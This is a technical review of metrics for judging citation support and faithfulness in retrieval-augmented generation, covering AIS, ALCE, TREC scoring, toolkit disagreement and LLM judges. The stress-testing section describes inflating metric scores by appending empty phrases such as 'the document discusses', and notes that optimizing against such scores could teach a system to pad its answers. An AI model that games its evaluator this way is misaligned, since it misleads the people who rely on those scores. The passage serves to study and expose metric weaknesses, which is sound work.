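Many RAG systems cite a source for each sentence of an answer. The evidence for a sentence is then only the passages it cites, so a sentence can be faithful to the retrieved text as a whole and still have a bad citation. If an answer correctly reports the 8 mmHg reduction but cites a page about recruiting patients, a reader who follows the citation won't find the figure.

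### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* meets it if a reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source the system supplied. Like other faithfulness checks, AIS tests whether the source supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

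Raters apply the test to what the sentence means in context. In one example, a system's answer about the musician George Harrison includes "he was 25 years old", meaning that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968 supports this, although it never states his age.

Raters work in two stages. They first read the output without its source and decide whether they can understand it, because people who have seen the source tend to fill in whatever a vague sentence leaves out. They then read the source and fail the output if any part of it lacks support. Each stage has its own score, and the second can mislead on its own. On 200 conversational questions, raters judged 82.6% of a small model's understandable answers attributable to the source, but they could understand only 43% of its answers, so about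 36% of all answers passed both stages.

Whether a rater judges that a passage supports a sentence sometimes depends on what the rater already knows. For example, a source might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A rater would have to know that these films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy to see that the source supports the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes.

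### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. Systems answer questions and cite up to three 100-word passages for each sentence. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters returns 1 if the cited passages entail the sentence and 0 if they don't.

Citation recall measures how many sentences have adequate citations. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

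recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The model reads all the passages in *C* together, and the answer's score is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if it meets both of these conditions:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone.
- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other passages support the sentence without it.

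A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Eleven patients stopped taking the drug during the 12-week trial" and cites three passages for it. One gives the length of the trial, one mentions the eleven patients and one gives the total of 412 adults. Together they support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Only the first two passages are necessary, so precision is 2/3.

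Gao and colleagues found that ALCE matched human labels for 85.1% of sentences on recall (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% of citations on precision (kappa 0.53). Agreement was lower on precision because the entailment model has no category for partial support. Suppose a sentence states two facts about a trial, including its length. If one cited passage contains both facts and another gives only the length, ALCE marks the second as irrelevant, whereas the human raters accepted such citations. The raters agreed that a citation was irrelevant in only 66.1% of the cases where ALCE had flagged it.

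The scores also became less accurate when a system used them to choose its answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised ALCE's recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. On a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions, recall rose by 10.2 points according to ALCE and 8.9 according to human judges.

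Citation scores reward copying, as other measures of support do. A program that returned the first two sentences of the top passage and cited that passage scored 98.7% on both recall and precision. ALCE's separate measure of correctness exposes this: the copied sentences scored 18.9%, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

Later metrics keep the same basic design. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes versions that replace the entailment model with a language model, and another, ALiiCE, that calculates recall and precision for each claim in a sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts ALCE's measures to sources that include more than text.

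### Partial support

*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well older metrics distinguish three levels of support. It used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had labelled, 52% as full support, 11% as partial and 36% as none. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing between two levels at a time. AutoAIS is the entailment model that ALCE uses.

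| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AlignScore | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

BERTScore almost matches AutoAIS at separating full support from none, probably because many bad citations are to passages on a different subject. It does better than AutoAIS at separating partial support from none, perhaps because a passage that supports half a sentence is on the same subject as the sentence. An entailment model is trained to reject any sentence that says more than the passage does, so it may be less likely to score a partly supporting passage above an irrelevant one.

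These results may overstate how well the metrics work in practice. The cited web pages were too long for most of the metrics, so Zhang and colleagues split the pages into chunks of up to 150 words and used evidence marked by the raters to identify the supporting chunks. Someone checking new answers would not have that evidence marked for them.

### TREC's weighted scores

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) calculate two scores from TREC's weights of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

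Weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations judged

Weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The weights add up to 1.5, so weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

The difference can be large. The organizers' own GPT-4o system had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.40 on the 22 topics that people judged from scratch, which implies that roughly two in five of its sentences had no citation. Some may not have needed one, such as an opening sentence that only introduces the subject.

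Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the assessors read only the first because judging them all would have been too expensive. Thakur and colleagues describe precision as a penalty for citing too much, but under this rule extra citations don't lower the score. The rule also underrates sentences that combine sources. The sentence about eleven patients and 12 weeks would get at most 0.5 because its first passage supports only part of it, whereas it would get full recall under ALCE.

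### How far GPT-4o agreed with the assessors

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with 10,907 labels from NIST's assessors, for answers to 36 topics from 45 submissions. GPT-4o read one sentence and one cited passage at a time, with instructions that included the "according to the citation" test. The assessors labelled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and for the other 14 they saw its label first. The kappas in this table, and the figures for how often both chose "partial", are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

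| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" according to assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-4o's "partial" labels that assessors shared | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o chose "full", assessor chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The rise from 56% to 72% is probably due in part to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen. Assessors became much more likely to accept GPT-4o's "partial" labels, where the right answer is often debatable. The most serious disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support, did not become rarer.

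Anchoring may be only part of the explanation, because a suggested label could also prompt an assessor to look again and find something they had missed, which would improve the human labels. The two sets of topics also differed, and one may have been easier. Researchers would need labels for the same citations under both conditions to separate these effects. Until then, 56% is the better estimate of how often GPT-4o matches an assessor working independently.

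Agreement on the ranking of whole systems was higher, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 for both measures in both conditions. If there were no ties, the two rankings disagreed on fewer than 105 of the 990 pairs of systems. Many pairs were easy to rank because the systems' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Missing data may explain some of the remaining disagreement. On the first 22 topics, one submission, webis-manual, ranked last on the assessors' labels and 19th on GPT-4o's. The human results list an average of 1.7 sentences per answer for it, and GPT-4o's results list 14.1, so the assessors' labels probably covered only a small part of its text.

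### Who was right when they disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors and had another person judge them independently. On the topics that the assessors had labelled without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

The assessors clearly made mistakes. One answer said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor chose "no support". In other cases, assessors accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they knew it was true. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a sentence.

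The sample excluded every citation on which GPT-4o and the trained assessor agreed, including any on which both were wrong, so the result does not show that GPT-4o is generally more accurate than the assessor. If the independent judge had accepted all the shared labels, the judge would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of all citations in the first condition and the assessor on about 70%, a much smaller gap than the one between 51% and 31%.

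It also depends on one judge's standard of support. The independent judge chose "full support" for half of the sample, while the assessors chose "no support" for 47% of it. A stricter judge might have agreed with the assessors more often.

A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors on the same sample. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, since language models often make the same mistakes. Both models labelled about half of the sample "partial support".

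### The 2025 track

In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the judgements of GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with those of NIST's assessors on 17 narratives. They report high agreement on the ranking of systems and call the model a reliable substitute for people for this purpose.

Its scores were too high for nearly every system, by very different amounts:

| System | Weighted recall, assessors | Weighted recall, GPT-OSS 120B |
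|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The assessors put rag25_qwen3_20_ag slightly ahead of hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, but the model put it far behind.

In the human scores, good citations are also a poor guide to coverage. The system with the best-supported sentences, no-llm-refined, had a strict vital recall of 0.06, the lowest of the 20 systems whose nuggets people assigned by hand. Kun-Third had the highest recall, 0.39, but scored only 0.36 for citation support. The two evaluations used different numbers of narratives, but that could hardly explain the reversal.

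### Did the model use the passage it cites?

A citation can support a sentence even if the model never used the passage to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from the document it cites, or it may have produced it from its training data and then found a document that agreed. The text and the citation are identical in both cases, so comparing them can't show which happened.

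Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. They call finding a source for an answer the model already had "post-rationalization". Citation faithfulness in this sense differs from an answer's faithfulness to its evidence.

Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. In one of ALCE's tests, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then cited the most similar retrieved passage for each sentence. On the "how" and "why" questions, these answers scored higher on correctness than those written from retrieved passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but their citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. Many of the statements were correct but resembled nothing in the retrieved text. When the program finds a good match, ALCE gives the citation a full score even though ChatGPT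 wrote the sentence from memory.

To test for post-rationalization in a model that writes its own citations, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained for RAG. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from retrieved documents, with citations attached to short phrases such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers added one of these phrases, without any context, to the end of a different document.
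3. The model answered again with the altered document in its input, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the same phrase.

A bare phrase added to the end of a document does not support a claim, so a citation to it suggests that the model was matching words. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had predicted it to be relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

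The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", and *CUE-R* (2026) repeats the figure in similar terms. But 57% is the rate at which one model cited deliberately altered documents in one condition, not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The model could have taken its answer from the original document and then cited the altered one as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text does not change how the model arrives at its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with a control the original lacked.

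A more direct approach is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. If someone edits the trial passage to give a reduction of 6 mmHg and the system still answers 8, the system is not relying on the passage for that figure. Deleting the passage is less informative, because a model that had read the figure there but also memorized it in training would give the same answer without the passage. *CUE-R* changes individual pieces of evidence in three ways, including removing them, and measures the effects on the output. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) runs each question once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, then compares the model's internal workings in the two runs.

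For a reader who only wants to verify a sentence, a supporting passage is enough, however the system found it. Whether the system answered from the documents or from memory matters more to an operator who expects to correct answers by updating the documents. If the trial's publisher fixes a misprint, a system that answers from memory may keep giving the old figure, and a citation check would reveal the problem only after the fix.

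## Do the common RAG evaluation toolkits agree with people and with one another?

Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik are toolkits that package metrics like those above, so developers can score a RAG system without building their own judge. The toolkits use different prompts and sometimes measure different things under the same name.

### Different computations called "faithfulness"

Under the definition in Ragas' *Faithfulness*, part of that toolkit's documentation, a claim counts only if the retrieved text supports it. Under the default rule in DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim counts unless the retrieved text contradicts it. Both toolkits then divide by the total number of claims. Answers A and D about the blood-pressure trial score 1.00 either way, but the two rules can give very different scores when an answer adds something:

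| Answer | Ragas | DeepEval, default |
|---|---|---|
| B: 18 mmHg, 12 weeks, dizziness | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C: 8 mmHg, plus the stroke remark | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A, if the retriever had found only a page about recruiting patients | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ragas ranks B above C, and DeepEval ranks them the other way round. In the last row, retrieval had failed, so the model must have answered from memory, yet DeepEval's score is perfect. Developers can change a setting so that ambiguous claims no longer count as faithful.

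DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about the rule. The FAQ on the same page says that a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, and Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, elsewhere describes the metric as checking for support. Developers can check which rule their version applies by giving it an answer like C.

DeepEval also has a mode in which the decision model Jev scores the whole response on three questions: whether the text supports every claim (weight 2), whether it contradicts none of them (weight 1) and how much of the response is grounded (weight 1). If Answer C scored 0, 1 and 0.5, its overall score would be (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.38, compared with 1.00 in the default mode.

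Other products score faithfulness differently. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, documentation for a monitoring service, describes the score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total number of statements, so a perfect answer would score 0. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* rates the response on five levels instead of counting claims, and uses the conversation so far as the evidence.

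### Four toolkits on one company's questions

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from all four toolkits on a system that the French telecommunications company Orange was developing. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about 479 internal documents, along with reference answers, and marked the passages that contained the information. The documents didn't answer 15 of the questions, so the system was supposed to say it didn't know. The system retrieved five passages per question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

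Two employees rated each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 was factual, relevant and suitably detailed. A 4 was factual but had too little or too much detail. A 3 had small errors or was an unnecessary "I don't know" reply. A 2 was factually incorrect, and a 1 was off-topic. The two employees' ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, and Brabant compared the metrics with the average of the two ratings.

The paper plots most of the correlations and prints only a few values:

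| Metric | What it compares | Correlation with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker precision, recall and F1 | Answer and reference answer | Very strong, especially recall |
| METEOR (word overlap) | Answer and reference answer | Surprisingly good, according to Brabant |
| Four "faithfulness" or "hallucination" metrics | Answer and retrieved text | Weak |
| Opik moderation | Answer alone, for harmful content | None |
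| RAGChecker claim recall | Reference answer and retrieved text | About 0.7 |
| Word-level recall | Marked passages and retrieved text | 0.35 |
| Document-level recall | Documents containing the marked passages and those retrieved | 0.05 |

The faithfulness metrics correlated weakly with the human ratings, so a developer can't use them in place of checking whether answers are correct. This doesn't show that they measure faithfulness badly, because the raters were judging correctness and relevance, and a faithful answer can be wrong. Brabant expected the weak correlations, since these metrics don't use the reference answer.

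RAGChecker's claim recall does not use the system's answer, so its correlation of about 0.7 with ratings of that answer is suspiciously high. Brabant suspects that the metric partly measures how easy a question is. Because the study had only one RAG system, a metric based only on the question could correlate well with the ratings, even though it would give every system the same score.

Claim recall may also have done better than word-level recall for a simpler reason. The same information often appears in several places in company documents, and claim recall, unlike word-level recall, gives credit when the retriever finds it somewhere other than the passage an employee marked.

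With 96 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.58 to 0.79, which is narrow enough to separate strong metrics from weak ones but too wide to rank the strong ones. Brabant's main recommendation is to include at least two RAG systems and compare their answers to the same question.

Ru and colleagues had used such a design to test RAGChecker. They took answers from eight systems, paired them by question, and had people choose between the answers in 280 pairs. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same question, its difficulty can't explain the preference. They report that RAGChecker matched these preferences significantly better than ten metrics from TruLens, Ragas, ARES and CRUD-RAG. They developed RAGChecker, but Brabant, who had no part in developing it, also found that it did well.

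### Twenty frameworks on the same 200 answers

In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) ran 20 evaluation frameworks on 200 examples from Friel and colleagues' RAGBench collection, each with a question, a retrieved text and an answer. Correlations between pairs of frameworks ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21.

The frameworks fell into three clusters. The average correlation was 0.55 within a cluster of LLM judges and 0.63 within a mixed cluster. The third cluster contained BERTScore, QAFactEval, RAGChecker, GaRAGe and HALT-RAG, and its average correlation was 0.01, so these five are outliers that disagree with one another as well as with the other frameworks.

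RAGChecker's place among the outliers seems to conflict with its results in the other two studies. This may be because its precision and recall need a reference answer, and the examples, as Neloy and Islam describe them, don't include one. RAGChecker may have run in an unusual form, or measured agreement with some other text while most frameworks measured support. Either would lower its correlation with those frameworks without making it worse at its intended task.

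Neloy and Islam conclude that the frameworks do not all measure the same thing. Their correlations support this. They also emphasize that 99.81% of the variation in scores (*I*²) reflects real differences between frameworks, but this adds little because it concerns the frameworks' average scores. They calculate it from their test statistic and the number of frameworks, as (10,055.63 − 19) / 10,055.63. Two frameworks could rank all 200 answers identically and still increase *I*² if one always scored 0.2 higher.

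The study compares the frameworks with one another, so it can't show which are right. A low correlation between two metrics also doesn't prove that both are bad. If every metric correlated at 0.46 with the true quality of the answers and their errors were independent, any two metrics would correlate at 0.46², or 0.21, the median Neloy and Islam found. The average of five such metrics would correlate at 0.76 with true quality. The higher agreement among LLM judges could mean that they are more accurate, or that they make the same mistakes.

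When Neloy and Islam combined verdicts across the clusters, 92.5% of the examples were "contested" and only 6% were unanimously faithful. The 92.5% is a poor guide to how often a developer's chosen toolkit is wrong, because unanimity becomes harder to reach as frameworks are added. If twenty frameworks were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, they would all agree on only about 12% of examples. Including a cluster whose members hardly correlate makes agreement rarer still.

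### Why some studies report much better agreement

*ragR*, which adds the Ragas metrics to the programming language R, reports "strong to very strong" agreement with people. Two annotators and the toolkit's judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled the same statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The last column shows how often a checker that accepted every statement would have matched the annotators, estimated from the published agreement and kappa figures.

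| Source | Statements | Annotators with each other | Judge with annotators | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95% (kappa 0.60) | 90% (kappa 0.26) | about 94% |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95% (kappa 0.62) | 93% (kappa −0.01) | about 94% |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96% (kappa 0.75) | 90% (kappa 0.30) | about 92% |

The judge did no better than a checker that marks every statement as supported. *ragR* attributes the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements, and emphasizes Gwet's AC1 instead, a statistic that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. But the annotators reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with one another on the same statements. They mostly agreed on which statements were unsupported, and the judge mostly picked different ones.

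Errors were scarce in *ragR* because every question had an answer in the source document. The annotators found only about eleven unsupported statements in the answers about the policy brief. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) criticizes the original validation of Ragas for using only two annotators, but adding worse answers would have helped *ragR* more than adding a third annotator.

The same model looks worse on a benchmark with many more errors. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) covers English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. Native speakers wrote the questions, five language models answered them from Wikipedia passages, and native annotators labelled all 2,322 sentences in the answers. Depending on the language, 26% to 38% of the sentences were unsupported.

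Agreement between the annotators was low in their early attempts in English. The researchers then gave them a flow chart and a third label for sentences that were hard to judge. Kappa rose to between 0.70 and 0.88 on the ten answers per language that three people labelled.

When asked only to decide whether a sentence was supported, GPT-4o mini had a balanced accuracy of 59.7%, not far above guessing. Adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised this to 71.6%. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, improved from 66.7% to 72.6%. Only the prompt changed, so much of each model's apparent weakness came from the missing guidelines. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may need less help.

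Scores also varied by language. With guidelines and a reasoning step, both models did worst in English, where GPT-4o mini scored 68.4% and Qwen 62.5%. In Hindi they scored 74.2% and 75.5%. This doesn't show that the judges understand Hindi better than English, because the questions weren't translations of one another and the errors differed. Faulty reasoning affected 10% of the English sentences and less than 2% in every other language. Hindi answers also more often closely paraphrased the passage, which is probably easier to check. A result from one set of questions may therefore not carry over to another.

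Two toolkits can also disagree when they use the same judge. *Deepchecks* (2026) tested the faithfulness metrics of Ragas and LangSmith, both with GPT-4o as the judge, along with its own, and reported the results as AUCs.

| Test set | Ragas | LangSmith | Deepchecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the 11 datasets in TRUE | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| SQuAD answers, half with errors added by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
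| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The difference between Ragas and LangSmith on SQuAD must come from their prompts and procedures. They barely differ on the other two sets. Deepchecks sells the product it reports as the winner, so the comparison between its rivals is more informative than its lead over them.

*Deepchecks* also combined each toolkit's metrics into an overall verdict of good or bad. On 100 answers from each of two customers, half of them good, Ragas was right 55% of the time for the first customer and 46% for the second, and LangSmith was right 58% and 54% of the time. On public datasets with artificially damaged answers, accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%. Artificial damage may be easier to spot than the faults customers object to, some of which may have nothing to do with the evidence.

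Changing the judge model within one toolkit can matter as much as changing the toolkit. Levy and colleagues scored 80 answers in Ragas with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average scores were close (0.879 and 0.860), but Kendall's tau across the answers was only 0.38, about the same as between GPT-5.1 and the two human experts (0.46 and 0.40). In a separate check on 220 examples, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 had a Pearson correlation of 0.44, well below GPT-5.1's 0.83 and 0.77 with the experts, though on different examples. A Ragas score for a single answer therefore means little unless the report names the judge.

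Agreement looks best when researchers compare whole systems by their average scores, because averaging cancels much of the noise. In *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), an LLM's correctness scores for 13 leading teams correlated highly with manual scores on 105 shared questions, and the same four teams led on both. But the LLM scored correctness, so the result is weak evidence of how well a toolkit's faithfulness metric would rank the same teams.

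### Combining metrics to fit human ratings

If metrics make different mistakes, a combination could predict human ratings better than any one of them. Malin and colleagues trained a model to do this using metrics based on LLM judgements, word overlap, embeddings, exact matches, and comparisons of graphs of the entities and relations in each text. They had 100 human judgements for each kind of task and kept some back for testing. The table gives correlations with the human ratings.

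| Task | Best single metric | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Malin and colleagues report an improvement on every task, but only the gain on long answers is large. Even that comparison is uneven, because the single-metric figures match those for the full set of judgements, while the figures for the combination come from the held-out part. If the held-out part contained 30 judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the combination's 0.795 would run from about 0.61 to 0.90, which includes the best single metric's 0.659.

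The learned weights are also odd. For long answers, the graph comparisons received 37% of the weight, although none of them alone correlated above 0.26 with the ratings. They may add information that the other metrics lack, or the model may have fitted noise in a small sample.

On the question-answering tasks, the raters compared each answer with a known correct one, so a high combined score indicates correctness rather than support from retrieved text. To fit a combined score that measures support, a RAG operator would need ratings of support, and probably a new set for each kind of answer, since word overlap had 30% of the weight for short answers but only 11% for summaries.

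## Which errors do support metrics miss, and what wrongly changes their scores?

Comparing a metric with human labels shows how often the metric is wrong, but not why. A stress test changes an answer or its evidence in a known way and checks whether the score responds as it should. Correcting an error should raise the score, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the score the same.

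In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran such tests on six metrics, using "factuality" to mean faithfulness to a source document. Four were the question-based QuestEval, the entailment-based SummaC-Conv, and the trained checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck. The other two were UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, prompted to score a summary's consistency with its source.

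### Cases where surface cues mislead

Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels from crude features, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source. They then applied it to summaries from other datasets. They called a summary "easy" if the network labelled it correctly and confidently, "hard" if the network was confidently wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

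All six metrics had a lower AUC on hard summaries than on easy ones. AUC dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and the judge. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same crude features.

Wrong human labels could also explain some of the drop. If an annotator mistakenly marked a nearly copied sentence as unsupported, the network would confidently predict the opposite label, and the summary would count as hard. Even a perfect metric would be scored as wrong on that summary. Seo and colleagues found many such labels in similar benchmarks, so the hard group probably contains a disproportionate share of them.

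### Corrections and harmless edits

The next test used summaries from GenAudit, a collection in which people had fixed errors with as few changes as possible. Ramprasad and Wallace compared the effect of these corrections on the scores with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases, synonyms and shorter sentences, all written by a language model. One edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place. The table also includes a later test that added a phrase with no content.

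| Metric | Score rises after a real correction | Score rises with an irrelevant source sentence | Score rises with an empty phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | no | no | no |
| SummaC-Conv | no | yes | yes |
| UniEval | yes | yes | yes |
| AlignScore | yes | yes | yes |
| MiniCheck | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | yes | no | hardly |

QuestEval barely reacted to real corrections, so its steadiness is no advantage. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised the other four specialized metrics' scores as much as a correction did, or more. Padding inflates claim-by-claim scores in the same way.

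MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave lower scores to rewrites that added negation without changing the meaning, such as "The drug did not fail to lower systolic pressure" for "The drug lowered systolic pressure". The judge was only slightly affected.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the rewording tests on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. Most rewrites hardly changed the scores from the larger, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, but harmless negation still did, especially in the legal texts. Harmless negation also changed UniEval's scores in all three collections, and AlignScore's scores for the legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing.

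Both studies rely on language models to rewrite text without changing its meaning. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked examples, while Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an entailment model. The entailment model is a weak check on rewrites involving negation because it may misread negation too.

### Raising a score with an empty sentence

To find phrases that might inflate scores, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric. These included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". A second phrase stated that the summary was consistent with the document.

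They first replaced each summary with one of these phrases. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the phrase scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors. This increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from much smaller ones.

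The paper's hand-picked examples help to explain the effect:

| Metric | Original claim | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase added | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is the average of the two sentence scores. Taking the minimum instead would stop the trick in these examples, because the false claim would still fail. In the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv examples, the combined score is above the average, so something besides averaging must be raising it.

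The same test works on Answer B, which gives the wrong blood-pressure reduction. Suppose a checker that averages sentence scores gives B's only sentence 0.10 and the added phrase 0.98. Adding the phrase raises B's score to 0.54, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, though B still reports 18 mmHg. A developer who trains a system to maximize such a score could unintentionally teach it to pad its answers this way.

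### Judges that trust their own knowledge

The judge did best on all these tests, but Ramprasad and Wallace suspected it might be relying on facts from its training instead of the supplied text. To check, they used ConflictBank, a collection of true claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false variant and a rewritten article that supports the false variant. The judge should score the true claim higher when given the real article and the false claim higher when given the rewritten one.

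With real articles, GPT-4o mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With rewritten articles, where the unsupported claim was true, this rose to 3.1%. The average gap between the two claims' scores also narrowed.

The judge therefore still followed the document in about 97% of cases. The 3.1% counts only reversals, so it shouldn't be read as the judge's error rate. An operator who accepts every claim above a fixed score could still accept a true but unsupported claim, even when the supported one scores higher.

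The judge's training probably explains both results, though it is not certain why the judge was more robust. A general language model is trained on enough text to recognize a paraphrase or a double negative, and it learns many facts from that text. The judge also rated each summary as a whole, which gives an empty sentence less influence than it has in an average.

Suppose Answer C's passage came from a novel in which high blood pressure protects people from strokes. The answer's remark that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke would then contradict the evidence, but a judge relying on its own knowledge might accept it. Changing the trial's 8 mmHg to 6 would be a poor test of this weakness, because the judge has no prior knowledge of an obscure trial to rely on.

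Newer models seem much less prone to the problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how well 13 judges could tell whether an answer matched a reference answer. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and told the judges to grade against whatever reference they received. The table gives accuracy on a set of science questions where the replacement was a random term of the same type.

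| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the incorrect reference. When the replacement reference agreed with a judge's prior knowledge, accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that prior knowledge caused the errors. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not fix them.

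Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and stress that larger models were not reliably better, but their results are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. The random replacement references were also often absurd, such as naming someone who isn't a footballer as the best goalkeeper. When the wrong references were plausible, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions instead of 49. The test used short reference answers, so its results may not apply to long documents.

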